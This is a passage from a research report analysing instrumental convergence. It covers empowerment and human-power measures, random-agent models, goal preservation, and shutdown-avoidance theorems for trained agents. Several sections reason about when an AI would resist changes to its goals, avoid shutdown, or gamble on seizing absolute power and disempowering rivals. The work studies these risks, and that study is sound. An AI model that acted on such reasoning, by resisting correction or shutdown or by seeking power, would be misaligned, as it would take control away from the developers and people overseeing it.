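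Even when everyone agrees on the outcomes, an agent may not choose the option with the most empowerment. With three outcomes, Tarsney's ruling-out option has an empowerment of 0.58 bits and his raising option has 0.21. If diamonds appear after the agent has ruled something out, you know for certain that it didn't name diamonds, whereas if they appear after it has raised something, you know only that it probably did. This difference matters to someone inferring the agent's action from the outcome, but a collector who wants one particular painting would still take the raising option. Salge and colleagues warn more generally that an agent maximizing empowerment won't seek out a desired state if that state has low empowerment.

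*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes an extreme case. A person has one of four goals, and a robot decides which controls will respond to her over the next three steps. One setting gives her seven switches that are unrelated to any of the goals. At each step she can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other setting lets her reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximized her empowerment would give her the switches and leave her unable to reach any of the four goals.

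This objection seems decisive against using empowerment as a guide to helping people. It is less decisive against using it when an agent's goals are unknown, because it assumes that nobody's goals concern the switches, and Tarsney's observer can't assume that. If every pattern of switches were an outcome an agent might value, the board would offer a great deal of power.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

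Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, bring goals back into the measure. They want an AI system to protect the power of the people around it without having to guess what each person wants. The measure lists goals a person might have, estimates how likely the person would be to reach each one if she pursued it, and combines the results:

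Individual power = log₂ Σ (C_g)^ζ, with the sum taken over the possible goals g.

C_g is the person's capability for goal g, and the exponent ζ controls how much reliability counts. Someone who can reach any of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits of power. With ζ set to 2, the sum of C_g^ζ is 2 for a choice between two certain outcomes, but only 4 × (1/2)², or 1, for a choice between two coin tosses that cover four outcomes. Yet if four people each wanted a different one of the four outcomes, two would prefer the certain outcomes and two would prefer the coin tosses, so the higher score for reliability comes from the exponent rather than from the number of people who would benefit.

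Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive much of this formula from axioms. One axiom is that adding an unreachable goal to the list changes nothing, and another is that a person's power over two unrelated situations should add up. Together with a preference for reliability, the axioms imply a logarithm of summed powers with ζ above 1, and Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural choice. They make C_g a discounted probability of reaching the goal, which they describe as a pragmatic choice of the simplest form their axioms allow. The axioms don't determine the discount rate, the list of goals, the model of how people behave when pursuing a goal, or what the AI system itself will do, which affects how much people can achieve.

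The list of goals has a large effect. The table compares Tarsney's two options with three outcomes, assuming a perfectly rational person and no discounting.

| Measure, in bits | Ruling out | Raising |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Individual power, each goal is one outcome, ζ = 1 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Individual power, each goal is one outcome, ζ = 2 | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| Individual power, each goal is either of two outcomes, ζ = 2 | 1.58 | 0.94 |

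People with two acceptable outcomes are easier to please than people with one, so the choice of list brings back the disagreement behind Proposition 5. Heitzig and Potham (2025) considered treating each final state as a goal but rejected this as too specific for complex environments. They also noted that the resulting list wouldn't behave well when someone refined the model of the world, which is the problem with the coloured lights. They propose using broader events that people might care about, drawing on what language models have learned about human goals. This is reasonable for a system that deals with people, but it uses information that Tarsney's observer doesn't have.

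Individual power is a measure meant to guide how an AI system treats people, so its failure to predict a random agent's choices is not a flaw. But it would be a mistake to use it for such predictions just because it measures power.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how much these measures disagree in 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each environment had 50 states in which a person had eight actions and could reach five outcomes with varying probabilities. They compared three measures: empowerment, a score that rises with individual power, and what they call goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happened. Goal revelation picked the same best state as empowerment in 57.8% of environments, and the same best state as the individual-power score in 41.8%. The measures agreed much better on the general order of states. The rank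 correlation between empowerment and the individual-power score was 0.58, so they ordered about 79% of pairs of states the same way.

The authors note that their simulation favours agreement, because every outcome was one of the person's possible goals and nothing resembled the useless switches. Even so, the results suggest that a score can be a fair rough guide in a world without anything like those switches. But an observer cannot tell from the scores alone which fifth of the comparisons will come out differently under another measure.

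### Ranking options by the likelier choice

An observer who knows the distribution of goals could compare options directly instead of scoring them, putting one above another whenever an agent is more likely to choose it. This relation predicts every choice between two options as well as the distribution allows, but it may not be a ranking.

When each agent wants just one outcome, picked at random, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each with probability 2/3, as in the earlier counterexample. The table shows the preference orders that produce this cycle.

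| The agent wants | Chance from A | Chance from B | Chance from C | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | A, C, B |
| Diamonds | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | B, A, C |
| The button | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | C, B, A |

Condorcet described the same pattern in elections in the eighteenth century. Each agent here has a consistent order of preference, and only the majority preferences form a cycle. The cycle remains after mixing in the 1% of other agents that makes the distribution admissible. Average value can't rank the three lotteries because it gives them all the same score. It gives any two single lotteries the same score if the distribution favours no outcome.

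If all three lotteries are offered at once, each agent picks its favourite, so each lottery has a one-in-three chance of being chosen. An observer who tried to work this out from pairwise comparisons would have no lottery to rank first, since each one loses to another by two to one.

Comparisons between pairs can mislead even when one option wins them all. Suppose a fourth lottery gives each outcome an equal chance. If the only alternative is paperclips for certain, two-thirds of the agents that want a single outcome choose the equal chances, because a one-in-three chance of getting what they want is better than none. The same is true if the alternative is diamonds or the button for certain, so the equal chances win every comparison by two to one. But if all four lotteries are available, no agent with any preference among the outcomes chooses the equal chances, because it can have its favourite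 for certain. This includes agents that want more than one outcome.

Real agents usually have more than two options, so this limits what an observer can do even with a well-supported distribution of goals. The observer can still make predictions by calculating what share of agents would choose each option from the set on offer. That calculation doesn't need a ranking, and adding or removing an option may change its result.

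Inclusion doesn't have this weakness, because no agent prefers the smaller option, whatever else is available. A third option may draw agents away from both, but a random agent will still be at least as likely to choose the larger option as the smaller one.

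## Choices in which convergent goals conflict

Staying alive and learning something can each count as inclusion if nothing else changes. But in many choices, an agent can get more of one thing on Bostrom's list only by giving up some of another. Neither option then offers everything the other does, so the observer has to ask how many agents would favour each.

Two options are unranked only if one is the likelier choice under some admissible distributions and the other is likelier under others. Finding two final goals that favour different options is not enough to show this. The four cases below use invented numbers, small enough to check the condition with the two kinds of agent from the proof of Proposition 5. Hard-to-please agents want exactly one outcome, and easy-to-please agents object to exactly one. As before, mixing in 1% of other agents makes either population admissible.

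### Survive with new goals or leave a successor

Developers plan to change an AI system's goals so that it will fill the world with diamonds. The system can accept the change and keep running, or it can shut down and hand its work to an older machine that has the system's original goals. The possible outcomes are again paperclips, diamonds and the button. If the system accepts, diamonds are certain. The older machine is less capable and can raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to only 60%, leaving the other two at 20% each.

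Accepting the new goals makes diamonds certain and rules out the other two outcomes, because the system will then want only diamonds. Leaving a successor keeps all three outcomes possible but makes none of them certain. A system that wants only paperclips will leave a successor, which gives it a 60% chance of paperclips instead of none. A system that wants only to avoid the button staying pressed will accept the new goals, because leaving a successor carries a 20% chance that the button stays pressed.

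To predict the choice, an observer would need to know how much diamonds are worth under the original goals. If paperclips are worth 1 and the button is worth 0, the system accepts the new goals when diamonds are worth more than 0.75.

The ranking also depends on the successor's ability. If the older machine could bring about any outcome for certain, the outcomes possible by leaving a successor would include all those possible by accepting the new goals, so inclusion would rank shutdown above survival. This ranking assumes that the system cares only about paperclips, diamonds and the button. A system whose final goal was to keep running would accept any new goals that let it. To represent that goal, the outcomes would have to specify which machine was running, and then the two options would have no outcome in common.

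### Pay for information or keep the resources

A robot truck has enough fuel to bring home one of three sealed crates. One contains copper, one glass and one salt, but the truck doesn't know which is which. It can take a crate at random, or use half its fuel to scan all three. If it scans them, it can pick the crate it wants, but it has only an even chance of getting that crate home. Otherwise it arrives with nothing. Whether or not it scans the crates, it can leave them behind.

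Scanning lets the truck choose what it carries, but it might then deliver nothing. If the truck's goal is to deliver only copper, it will scan, because scanning raises its chance of getting copper from 1/3 to 1/2. If its goal is to deliver any crate, it will take one at random, because that is certain to succeed.

We still need to know how much the agent minds getting the wrong crate. Suppose copper is worth 1, arriving with nothing is worth 0, and glass and salt are each worth *v*. A random crate is worth (1 + 2*v*)/3 on average and scanning for copper is worth 1/2, so the truck scans if *v* is below 1/4.

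### Control one thing fully or several things slightly

A city has a port, a power station and a railway. Without interference, each is equally likely to be open or closed tomorrow. An agent can take full control of the port and leave the other two to chance, or it can gain some influence over all three, so that each independently has a 70% chance of ending up as the agent wants.

| Final goal | Control the port | Influence all three |
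|---|---|---|
| The port is open | 1 | 0.7 |
| As many as possible are open (expected number) | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| All three are open | 0.25 | 0.343 |
| At least one is open | 1 | 0.973 |

Controlling the port lets the agent guarantee one service but gives it no say in the others, while influence over all three gives it some say in each but no guarantee of any. The choice doesn't depend only on how many services the agent cares about, since the last two goals both concern all three and still favour different options. An agent that needs every service to go right wants influence over all of them, whereas one that only needs to prevent them from all going wrong can do so through the port alone. The observer therefore has to know how the services combine in the agent's goal, as well as which ones appear in it.

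### Expand openly or stay small

An agent has enough money to plant a garden. It could openly try to raise more, but people who distrust it may object. There is a 30% chance that it succeeds and can then choose between the garden, a bridge and a canal. Otherwise its opponents confiscate everything and it can make none of them.

Expanding makes the bridge and the canal possible but gives up the certainty of a garden. An agent that wants only the bridge will expand, because it can't get a bridge any other way, while an agent that wants something built, no matter what, will plant the garden.

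For an agent between these extremes, the choice can depend on the strength of the opposition. If the agent values the bridge at 1, the garden at 0.4 and nothing at 0, it expands when its chance of success is above 40%. But an observer who knows the chance of success and nothing about the goal still can't rank the options, because the agent that wants the bridge will expand at any chance above zero, while the agent that wants something built will stay small at any chance below certainty.

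The table gives the share of agents that choose one option from each pair, with indifferent agents split evenly.

| Option | Hard-to-please agents | Easy-to-please agents |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a successor | 67% | 33% |
| Scan the crates | 88% | 38% |
| Influence all three services | 100% | 0% |
| Expand openly | 63% | 38% |

The likelier choice changes in every row, so all four pairs are unranked.

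### Why knowing that both means are useful doesn't help

In each case, both options serve something on Bostrom's list. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin 2024), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin asks what it means to serve a goal. He starts from the widely held view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals. For example, you have a reason to put up your umbrella if that promotes your goal of staying dry, but not if the umbrella is full of holes or you want to get wet.

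Sharadin uses this view to set out Bostrom's argument in three steps.

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of resources if and only if doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have.
3. So almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire them.

Sharadin accepts the first premise and grants that the argument is valid, so its soundness depends on the second premise. Nobody can assess that premise without an account of promotion. He considers two kinds of account from the philosophical literature, one based on probability and the other on how well an act fits a goal. He argues that accepting either one undermines Bostrom's worrying conclusion.

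On a simple version of the probability account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would. For the truck that wants copper, scanning raises the chance of success from zero to 1/2, and taking a crate at random raises it to 1/3. Both acts promote the goal, but that isn't enough to rank them or tell us which one the truck will choose. We could compare the increases, but if the truck also has some use for glass and salt, we would need to know how much weight to give the probability of getting each material.

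Expected utility provides those weights, so Tarsney and Gallow can compare options by asking which is worth most to the agent, without a separate theory of promotion. But the weights are the agent's utilities, which the observer doesn't know.

Adding more convergent means to the list only makes conflicts between them more common. Sharadin points out that philosophers have often used convergent reasons to reach more cheerful conclusions than Bostrom's. On one common reading, Kant argued that people with limited abilities will sometimes need help, whatever their goals, and so have reason to want a world in which people help each other. John Rawls argued that certain "primary goods" are worth having whatever one's idea of a good life is. An agent that openly grabs resources may gain a primary good but lose other people's willingness to help.

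### How Gallow samples an agent's desires

Gallow gets definite probabilities by assuming more than Tarsney does about how an agent's goals vary. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. A desire function gives a number to each "world", meaning each complete way that things might turn out, and the number measures how well that world satisfies Sia's desires. Gallow says that Sia's desires are randomly sampled if the observer's probabilities meet three conditions:

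- The expected number is the same for every world. He calls it μ.
- The number for any world is as likely to be above μ by a given amount as below it by that amount.
- Learning how much Sia likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much it likes the others.

For some results he also assumes that all the numbers follow the same normal distribution, or bell curve. Tarsney's random agents don't have to meet the second or third condition, so his proof can use populations made up almost entirely of one type.

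Like Tarsney's agents, Sia maximizes expected utility. Gallow proves that if two acts have different expected consequences, a randomly sampled Sia is equally likely to prefer either. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent quantities, each as likely to raise the sum as to lower it. So if Sia faces just two acts and makes no later choices, nothing is a convergent means. Gallow finds biases only when Sia has more than two acts or will make later choices.

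With three or more acts, Sia is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Gallow measures this by the magnitude of an act's probability distribution:

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²), with the sum taken over all worlds W, where P_A(W) is the probability of W if Sia does act A.

The magnitude is 1 for an act whose result is certain, 0.71 for one with two equally likely results and 0.5 for one with four. If desires are normally distributed, the spread of Sia's possible expected utilities for an act is proportional to its magnitude. The spread is smaller for an act with many possible results because its expected utility averages the good and the bad. An act with a greater spread is more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst.

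The effect is modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Acts with one, two and four equally likely results would have the same probabilities. Gallow also proves a lower limit on the probability of each act in grand world decisions, where no outcome can follow from two different acts. Each act has an even chance of beating any rival, and beating one rival makes it no less likely to beat another. Each of *n* acts is therefore best with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

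The bias towards preserving desires depends on later choices. Suppose Sia cares only about which of two prizes it gets, and is equally likely to prefer either. It can keep its desires and then choose a prize, or accept new desires that will make it take the first. If it prefers the second prize, it wants to keep its desires. If it prefers the first, it is indifferent, because it gets that prize either way. With ties split evenly, it keeps its desires three times in four.

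Gallow shows that the bias remains if Sia may also care about the change itself. Sia now compares three worlds. In one, it changes its desires and gets the first prize, and in the other two, it keeps them and gets the first or the second prize. Gallow concludes that Sia is more than 50% likely to keep its desires. If the values Sia assigns to the three worlds come from the same distribution, the exact probability is 2/3, because it keeps its desires in two of the three worlds.

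Later choices also produce a more general bias towards keeping choices open. In Gallow's example, Sia sees one prize a day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes whose values come from the same distribution, the first is the best only one time in ten, so Sia waits on the first day 90% of the time. Gallow finds this kind of bias both in agents that commit to a complete plan at the start and in agents that decide one step at a time by predicting their own later choices.

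### Why survival and resources don't get a general advantage

None of this amounts to a bias towards most of the goals on Bostrom's list. Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining technology or intelligence leaves less to chance. If anything, greater intelligence may leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what it will choose once it is more intelligent. If Sia is very disruptive, its survival may also make the future less predictable than its death would. As for resources, he describes an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to accumulate resources would just delay it.

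Keeping choices open can also conflict with staying alive. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. He argues that if Sia plans ahead and sticks to its plan, it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because most of the available plans begin with playing. Even with only two rounds and normally distributed desires, Sia plays the first round about 64% of the time.

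This result looks strange because we assume that Sia doesn't want to die. In Gallow's model, Sia is as likely to want a world that includes dying in the first round as any other world. Tarsney instead treats death as the loss of influence over outcomes that the agent could also have brought about alive. The two results don't contradict each other, since they rest on different descriptions of the outcomes of dying. An observer using either result has to decide which description suits the agent.

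Gallow also warns against reading too much into the biases he finds. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they aren't likely to say either. Similarly, an agent can be more likely to choose one means than any other and still be unlikely to choose it.

### Whether the model leaves out the useful actions

A commenter on Gallow's 2023 draft objected that none of his models includes anything like the actions on Bostrom's list. Convergent means are supposed to put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later, which can't happen in a single choice between fixed acts. The commenter proposed a world with a million time steps, described at each step by 1,000 numbers, and an agent with a random utility function over the whole history. The agent could make small changes to the numbers directly. It could also use early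 steps to develop technology that makes later changes larger, acquire resources that give it more control, or increase its intelligence to improve its predictions. The commenter thought it clear that most agents would do these things first.

Gallow replied that he had set out to prove things about every decision, not about one in particular. He also thought that two of the biases he had identified would conflict in the proposed world. One favours early actions that lead to more choices, because more plans begin with them. The other counts against plans that rely on new technology, because they are less predictable. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

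The commenter then revised the example to remove both biases. In the new version, everything is known in advance, the number of available actions never changes, and technology makes each later change ten times as large. The commenter added that comparing two complete plans is different from asking how the best plan begins. Gallow's prize example supports this distinction. For any two prizes, each is equally likely to be the better one, yet waiting on the first day is best nine times in ten.

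Whether technology has an advantage in the revised world depends on whether learning about some worlds reveals anything about others. Suppose the value of each history is an independent draw from the same distribution, and equally many histories follow each first action. Then every first action is equally likely to lead to the best history. Larger changes don't help, because a distant result is no more likely to be good than a nearby one.

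Technology helps an agent if similar histories have similar values. Suppose an agent has ten steps and wants to make a number as high as possible. If it can change the number by 0.01 per step, it can raise it by 0.1 in total. If it spends the first step on technology that allows changes of 0.1, it can raise the number by 0.9 in the remaining nine steps. An agent that wants the number to be as low as possible benefits just as much.

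Other commenters criticized the independence condition on these grounds, and they seem to be right about most goals that anyone can describe. A paperclip maker values a world with 1,000 paperclips about as much as one with 1,001. But an observer who relies on this similarity is no longer ignorant of the agent's goals. Tarsney's condition that no outcome gets special treatment also rules out assuming that some pairs of outcomes are more similar than others. The case for technology and resources is stronger if goals have some structure, but the observer needs evidence that they do.

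### Whether rational agents must keep their goals

Gallow's model supports goal preservation more strongly than anything else on Bostrom's list. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that an agent can give up a goal without being instrumentally irrational.

Suppose that on Thursday a robot has the goal of watering a tree on Friday. It will lose this goal overnight unless it presses a button, which it doesn't do. On Thursday it isn't yet time to water the tree, and by Friday, when the robot leaves the tree dry, watering it is no longer one of its goals. According to Southan and colleagues, the robot never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

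They don't predict that agents will abandon their goals, and keeping the goal could still make it much more likely that the tree gets watered. Their argument relies on distinguishing means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Dropping a worthwhile goal on a whim may be a failure of ends-rationality, but the case for convergent goals is about means and is supposed to apply to agents whatever their ends.

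One reply is that pressing the button is a means to getting the tree watered, so the robot should have pressed it on Thursday. Southan and colleagues agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack the means you need. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the robot can't have failed to achieve the goal while it still has that goal.

This exception seems hard to defend. Someone who needs to open a safe on Friday and throws away the only key on Thursday acts irrationally on Thursday, whatever happens to her goals overnight. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, gives a standard requirement that fits the case. If at some time you intend an end and believe a step is necessary for it, you ought at that time to intend the step. On Thursday the robot intends that the tree be watered and knows that this requires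 pressing the button, so it already violates the requirement. Ferrero doubts it is obvious that rationality constrains how attitudes held at different times fit together, but this reply doesn't need such constraints.

Another reply draws on Sergio Tenenbaum's idea, discussed by Andreou (2023), that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment during it. If Tenenbaum is right, Southan and colleagues can't show that the robot is rational just by examining Thursday and Friday separately.

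Part of the dispute is about what it means to have a goal. Suppose a machine expects to make 100 paperclips tomorrow but could switch tonight to the goal of sitting still. If it judges tomorrow by its present goal, switching would mean 100 fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal. If it cares only about what happens today, it is indifferent. If it judges each day by the goal it will have that day, it may prefer to switch, because it is more likely to succeed at sitting still than at making paperclips.

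Tarsney's random agents and Gallow's Sia each use one utility function to evaluate everything that follows from their choice, like the machine that judges tomorrow by its present goal. The timing argument therefore doesn't weaken the case for goal preservation in agents like these. But an observer who knew only that a machine was making paperclips today couldn't tell which of the three it was.

Even an agent that judges the whole future by its present goal sometimes has reason to let that goal change. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button changes the agent's goal to pressing the right one, and pressing the right button changes it back. An agent determined to preserve its original goal would therefore never press the left button.

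## When a partial ranking predicts behaviour

The robot truck and the city were hard cases because each option excluded something that the other included. Absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1, excludes nothing. It covers the whole triangle of lotteries, so it includes every other option, and no expected utility maximizer would prefer anything else. If every outcome has some chance under the alternative whatever the agent does, the alternative lies in the interior of the triangle, and every agent that prefers some outcomes to others strictly prefers absolute power.

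Nobody is likely to have absolute power. Tarsney thinks it may even be impossible if we describe outcomes finely enough, or if it is irrational to be certain of anything about the world. But he argues that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because the value of an option changes only slightly when its lotteries change slightly. If some future AI systems have a good chance of getting that much power, the gaps in the ranking may not matter much for predicting what they do.

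His argument mostly works, though nearly absolute power doesn't rank above every other option. Suppose an agent can raise the probability of any one of three outcomes to 98%, leaving the other two at 1% each. Whatever its goals, it does better than with the earlier raising option (60%, 20% and 20%). But it can't rule an outcome out completely, so an easy-to-please agent gets an expected utility of only 0.99, compared with 1 from ruling out its one bad outcome. Since an admissible distribution can consist almost entirely of such agents, the two options are unranked. Still, only very unusual agents do better by ruling out an outcome. If the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, an agent must value its middle outcome above 48/49. With independent, uniform utilities, that is about 2% of agents, and none of them gains more than 0.01.

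When many agents are indifferent, a small change in an option's lotteries can sharply change the probability of choosing it, although Tarsney also claims that this probability changes gradually. Agents that like paperclips best are indifferent between absolute power and certain paperclips, and a random agent chooses power five times in six, or about 83% of the time. If the power is only 98% reliable, those agents all take the paperclips, and the figure drops to about 66%. The result for the two rooms was fragile in the same way.

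### What an agent would risk for absolute power

Tarsney leaves open how likely an agent is to seek power when it may well fail and failure would leave it worse off, though he considers this the most interesting calculation. A small gamble gives part of the answer. All the worked figures in this section, including those for the gamble, are this report's own calculations.

If the agent does nothing, paperclips, diamonds and the button each have a one-in-three chance. If it gambles, it gets absolute power with probability 1 − *p* and uses it to bring about its favourite outcome; otherwise it gets its least favourite. If the favourite outcome is worth 1, the middle one *m* and the least favourite 0, doing nothing is worth (1 + *m*)/3 and gambling is worth 1 − *p*, so the agent gambles if *p* is below (2 − *m*)/3.

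Since *m* lies between 0 and 1, every agent with any preferences gambles when the chance of failure is below 1/3, and none do when it is above 2/3. Between these limits, the choice depends on *m*. If utilities are independent and uniform, 80% of agents gamble at a 40% chance of failure, half at a 50% chance, and 20% at a 60% chance.

The range in which all agents agree narrows as the number of outcomes grows. With 100 equally likely outcomes, an agent that objects to only one already has a 99% chance of being satisfied, so it won't accept more than a 1% risk of that outcome. An agent that wants only one of the 100 will accept a risk of almost 99% of not getting it.

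But it is pessimistic to assume that failure always brings whatever the agent likes least. An AI system that tried to seize power and failed would probably face the same consequence whatever its goals, such as its developers shutting it down. Tarsney's diagram of a risky bid for power also has a fixed bad outcome. The table shows the share of agents that gamble if failure instead always leads to the button staying pressed.

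| Chance of failure | Easy to please | Independent, uniform utilities | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% | 100% |
| 60% | 67% | 73% | 100% |
| 80% | 67% | 57% | 33% |

Below a failure rate of 2/3, at least two agents in three gamble under every admissible distribution. The only agents that might refuse are those that like the button least, and each outcome is equally likely to be the least liked. Above 2/3, the options are unranked, as the last row shows.

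A version of this result holds for any number of outcomes, as long as they are all equally likely if the agent does nothing:

1. For each outcome, measure how far it falls short of the agent's favourite.
2. By gambling, the agent expects to fall short by *p* times the button's shortfall. By doing nothing, it expects to fall short by the average over all the outcomes.
3. It therefore refuses only if the button's shortfall is at least 1/*p* times the average. If the chance of failure is 25%, for example, the button has to be at least four times as far below the favourite as the average outcome is.
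4. At most a quarter of the outcomes can be four times as far below as the average, because otherwise they would pull the average up. In general, at most a fraction *p* of the outcomes can be bad enough.
5. The observer has no reason to think the button is one of them rather than any other outcome. So a random agent refuses with a probability of at most *p*.

So if a bid for absolute power is more likely than not to succeed, a random agent is more likely than not to make it, and an observer can predict this without knowing whether agents are easy or hard to please. This prediction is much more useful than any available for the truck or the city. But it depends on the agent's starting point, because an agent whose present prospects are close to the best it can imagine has little to gain and may refuse even a small risk if failure would leave it much worse off.

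### A world of many rivals

Tarsney contrasts this with a future in which AI systems live among many others of similar strength, much as people do now. Even the most powerful person today can't arrange the world however they like. Seeking power is often dangerous, and it rules out some things worth having, such as a quiet private life.

The table shows how much the size of the prize matters in the gamble where failure brings the agent's worst outcome. It gives the highest risk of failure that three kinds of agent would accept for absolute power, for the 98% version, and for the modest ability to raise the probability of one outcome to 60%.

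| Utility of middle outcome | Absolute power | 98% power | 60% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 49% | 29% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 17% |

An agent will accept almost as much risk of disaster for nearly absolute power as for absolute power. It will accept much less for a modest gain in power. If it likes two of the three outcomes equally, it will risk only a one-in-six chance of disaster for that gain. With more rivals, the gain shrinks and the risk probably rises as well, so there are fewer pairs of options that all agents rank the same way.

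A second difficulty is that an agent in such a world has to choose between kinds of partial power, such as money, allies or a secure position, and these can be unranked in the same way as ruling out and raising.

Rivals also affect whether an agent that seeks power will disempower others. As Tarsney defines power, one agent's power needn't reduce another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. But if they want different toppings and won't give way, one person can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it. So an agent that seeks power will tend to disempower others to the extent that they want different things and resist. Tarsney leaves the exact conditions to later work.

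### A trained agent in a new situation

The share of agents that gamble is evidence about a particular AI system only if the system resembles a random agent. This assumes both that the system pursues some goal consistently, roughly as an expected utility maximizer would, and that its goal is as likely to favour one outcome as another. Inclusion and interior inclusion require only the first assumption, while the predictions about what most agents do require both.

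Developers train systems to do particular things rather than picking their goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argued that training still doesn't remove enough of the worrying goals. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act in ways that earn more reward. They wanted to show that trained agents are likely to develop a tendency to seek power, and that this tendency helps predict what they will do in situations they haven't met before.

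Their central idea is the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fit both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

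Suppose the agent meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. The argument uses Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about options that contain several copies of another option.

1. The rewards of states that the agent has never visited made no difference in training. We can therefore swap those rewards among themselves, and the new reward function will still be in the set.
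2. Take a goal in the set under which shutting down is best. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. But there may be other states that it can return to again and again.
3. If the agent is patient enough, its visits to one of these recurrent states count for more than one visit after discounting. Since shutting down was best anyway, the single reward for shutdown must be larger than the reward for each visit to the recurrent state.
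4. Swap these two rewards. The larger one now belongs to a state that the agent can visit repeatedly, so it avoids shutdown.
5. If there are *n* suitable recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* different counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in each group of permutations therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

For example, suppose the agent needs three steps to reach a corner and can then stay there forever. With a discount rate of 0.9, its time in the corner counts as 8.1 visits. If shutdown is worth 5 and each visit to the corner is worth 0.5, shutdown is the better option, at 5 versus 4.05. After the two values are swapped, the corner is better, at 40.5 versus 0.5. With a discount rate of 0.5, the agent's time in the corner would count as only half a visit, and the argument wouldn't apply.

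With nine such states, the result implies that at least 90% of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This prediction doesn't require knowing which goal the agent has learned. For this result, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal during training and that this goal is drawn at random from the compatible set. They also assume that the numbers of states and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, the agent is patient, and the new situation is completely cut off from the old ones.

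Several of these matter a great deal. If every step reduces the agent's reward, as it would for a robot that wants to finish a chore quickly, ending the process may lose the least reward both before and after the swap. It also matters that the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' original theorem an agent in the shutdown state kept collecting it. And because the result counts recurrent states, describing the same situation in finer detail can turn 90% into 99%. Thorstad exploits this weakness with Dreamland.

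The most doubtful assumption, though, is the random draw. It implies that training has no influence on what the agent wants in new situations beyond what it had to learn for the old ones. In CoinRun, training did have such an influence. When the coin was moved, the agent's behaviour was mistaken but a natural extension of what it had done before.

### Turner's doubts about his own theorems

Turner made much the same objection to Krakovna and Kramar's argument, and extended it to his own work. He has said he regrets the thousands of hours he spent on the power-seeking theorems and sometimes imagines retracting one or both papers. He objects that the papers encourage people to think of a reward function as what a trained system wants, though he didn't find an error in the proofs.

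In practice, he argues, a reward is a number that the training program uses to decide how strongly to adjust a network after each action. A network can become very good at earning rewards without representing them, and nothing in the training method guarantees that earning more will be one of its goals. On this view, the set of possible reward functions isn't the set of goals a system might end up with, so the share of reward functions that favour an action isn't the probability that a trained system will take it.

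Turner supports this with a network trained to guide a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five region in the top right corner. A huge variety of reward functions are consistent with that training, and most of them would have the mouse do something unrelated to cheese or corners in an unfamiliar maze. But the network tended to head for the top right and sometimes went after the cheese, roughly as he had predicted by asking what its training had reinforced. He also compares this to arithmetic, where almost every function that gets 992 training sums right gets most other four-digit sums wrong, but networks trained on those sums learn to add.

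Turner asks whether assuming a random reward function would have helped us to predict the network's behaviour beforehand, and for the mouse it wouldn't have. One could reply that a network may behave exactly as if it were maximizing some reward function even if no part of it stores one. Turner accepts that we can nearly always find such a function afterwards, but his question is about prediction.

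Krakovna replied that she hadn't claimed to predict which goal an agent would learn, only that avoiding shutdown would be a good idea under most goals, including the sort of motives that Turner expects. This seems partly right. A mouse that wants to reach the top right corner can't get there if someone switches it off. But that conclusion comes from noticing that survival serves this particular goal, not from the count of *n*/(*n* + 1), which relied on the random draw. The conclusion also assumes that the network plans ahead. A network with only a habit of moving up and right would walk past a shutdown lever without treating it as a threat.

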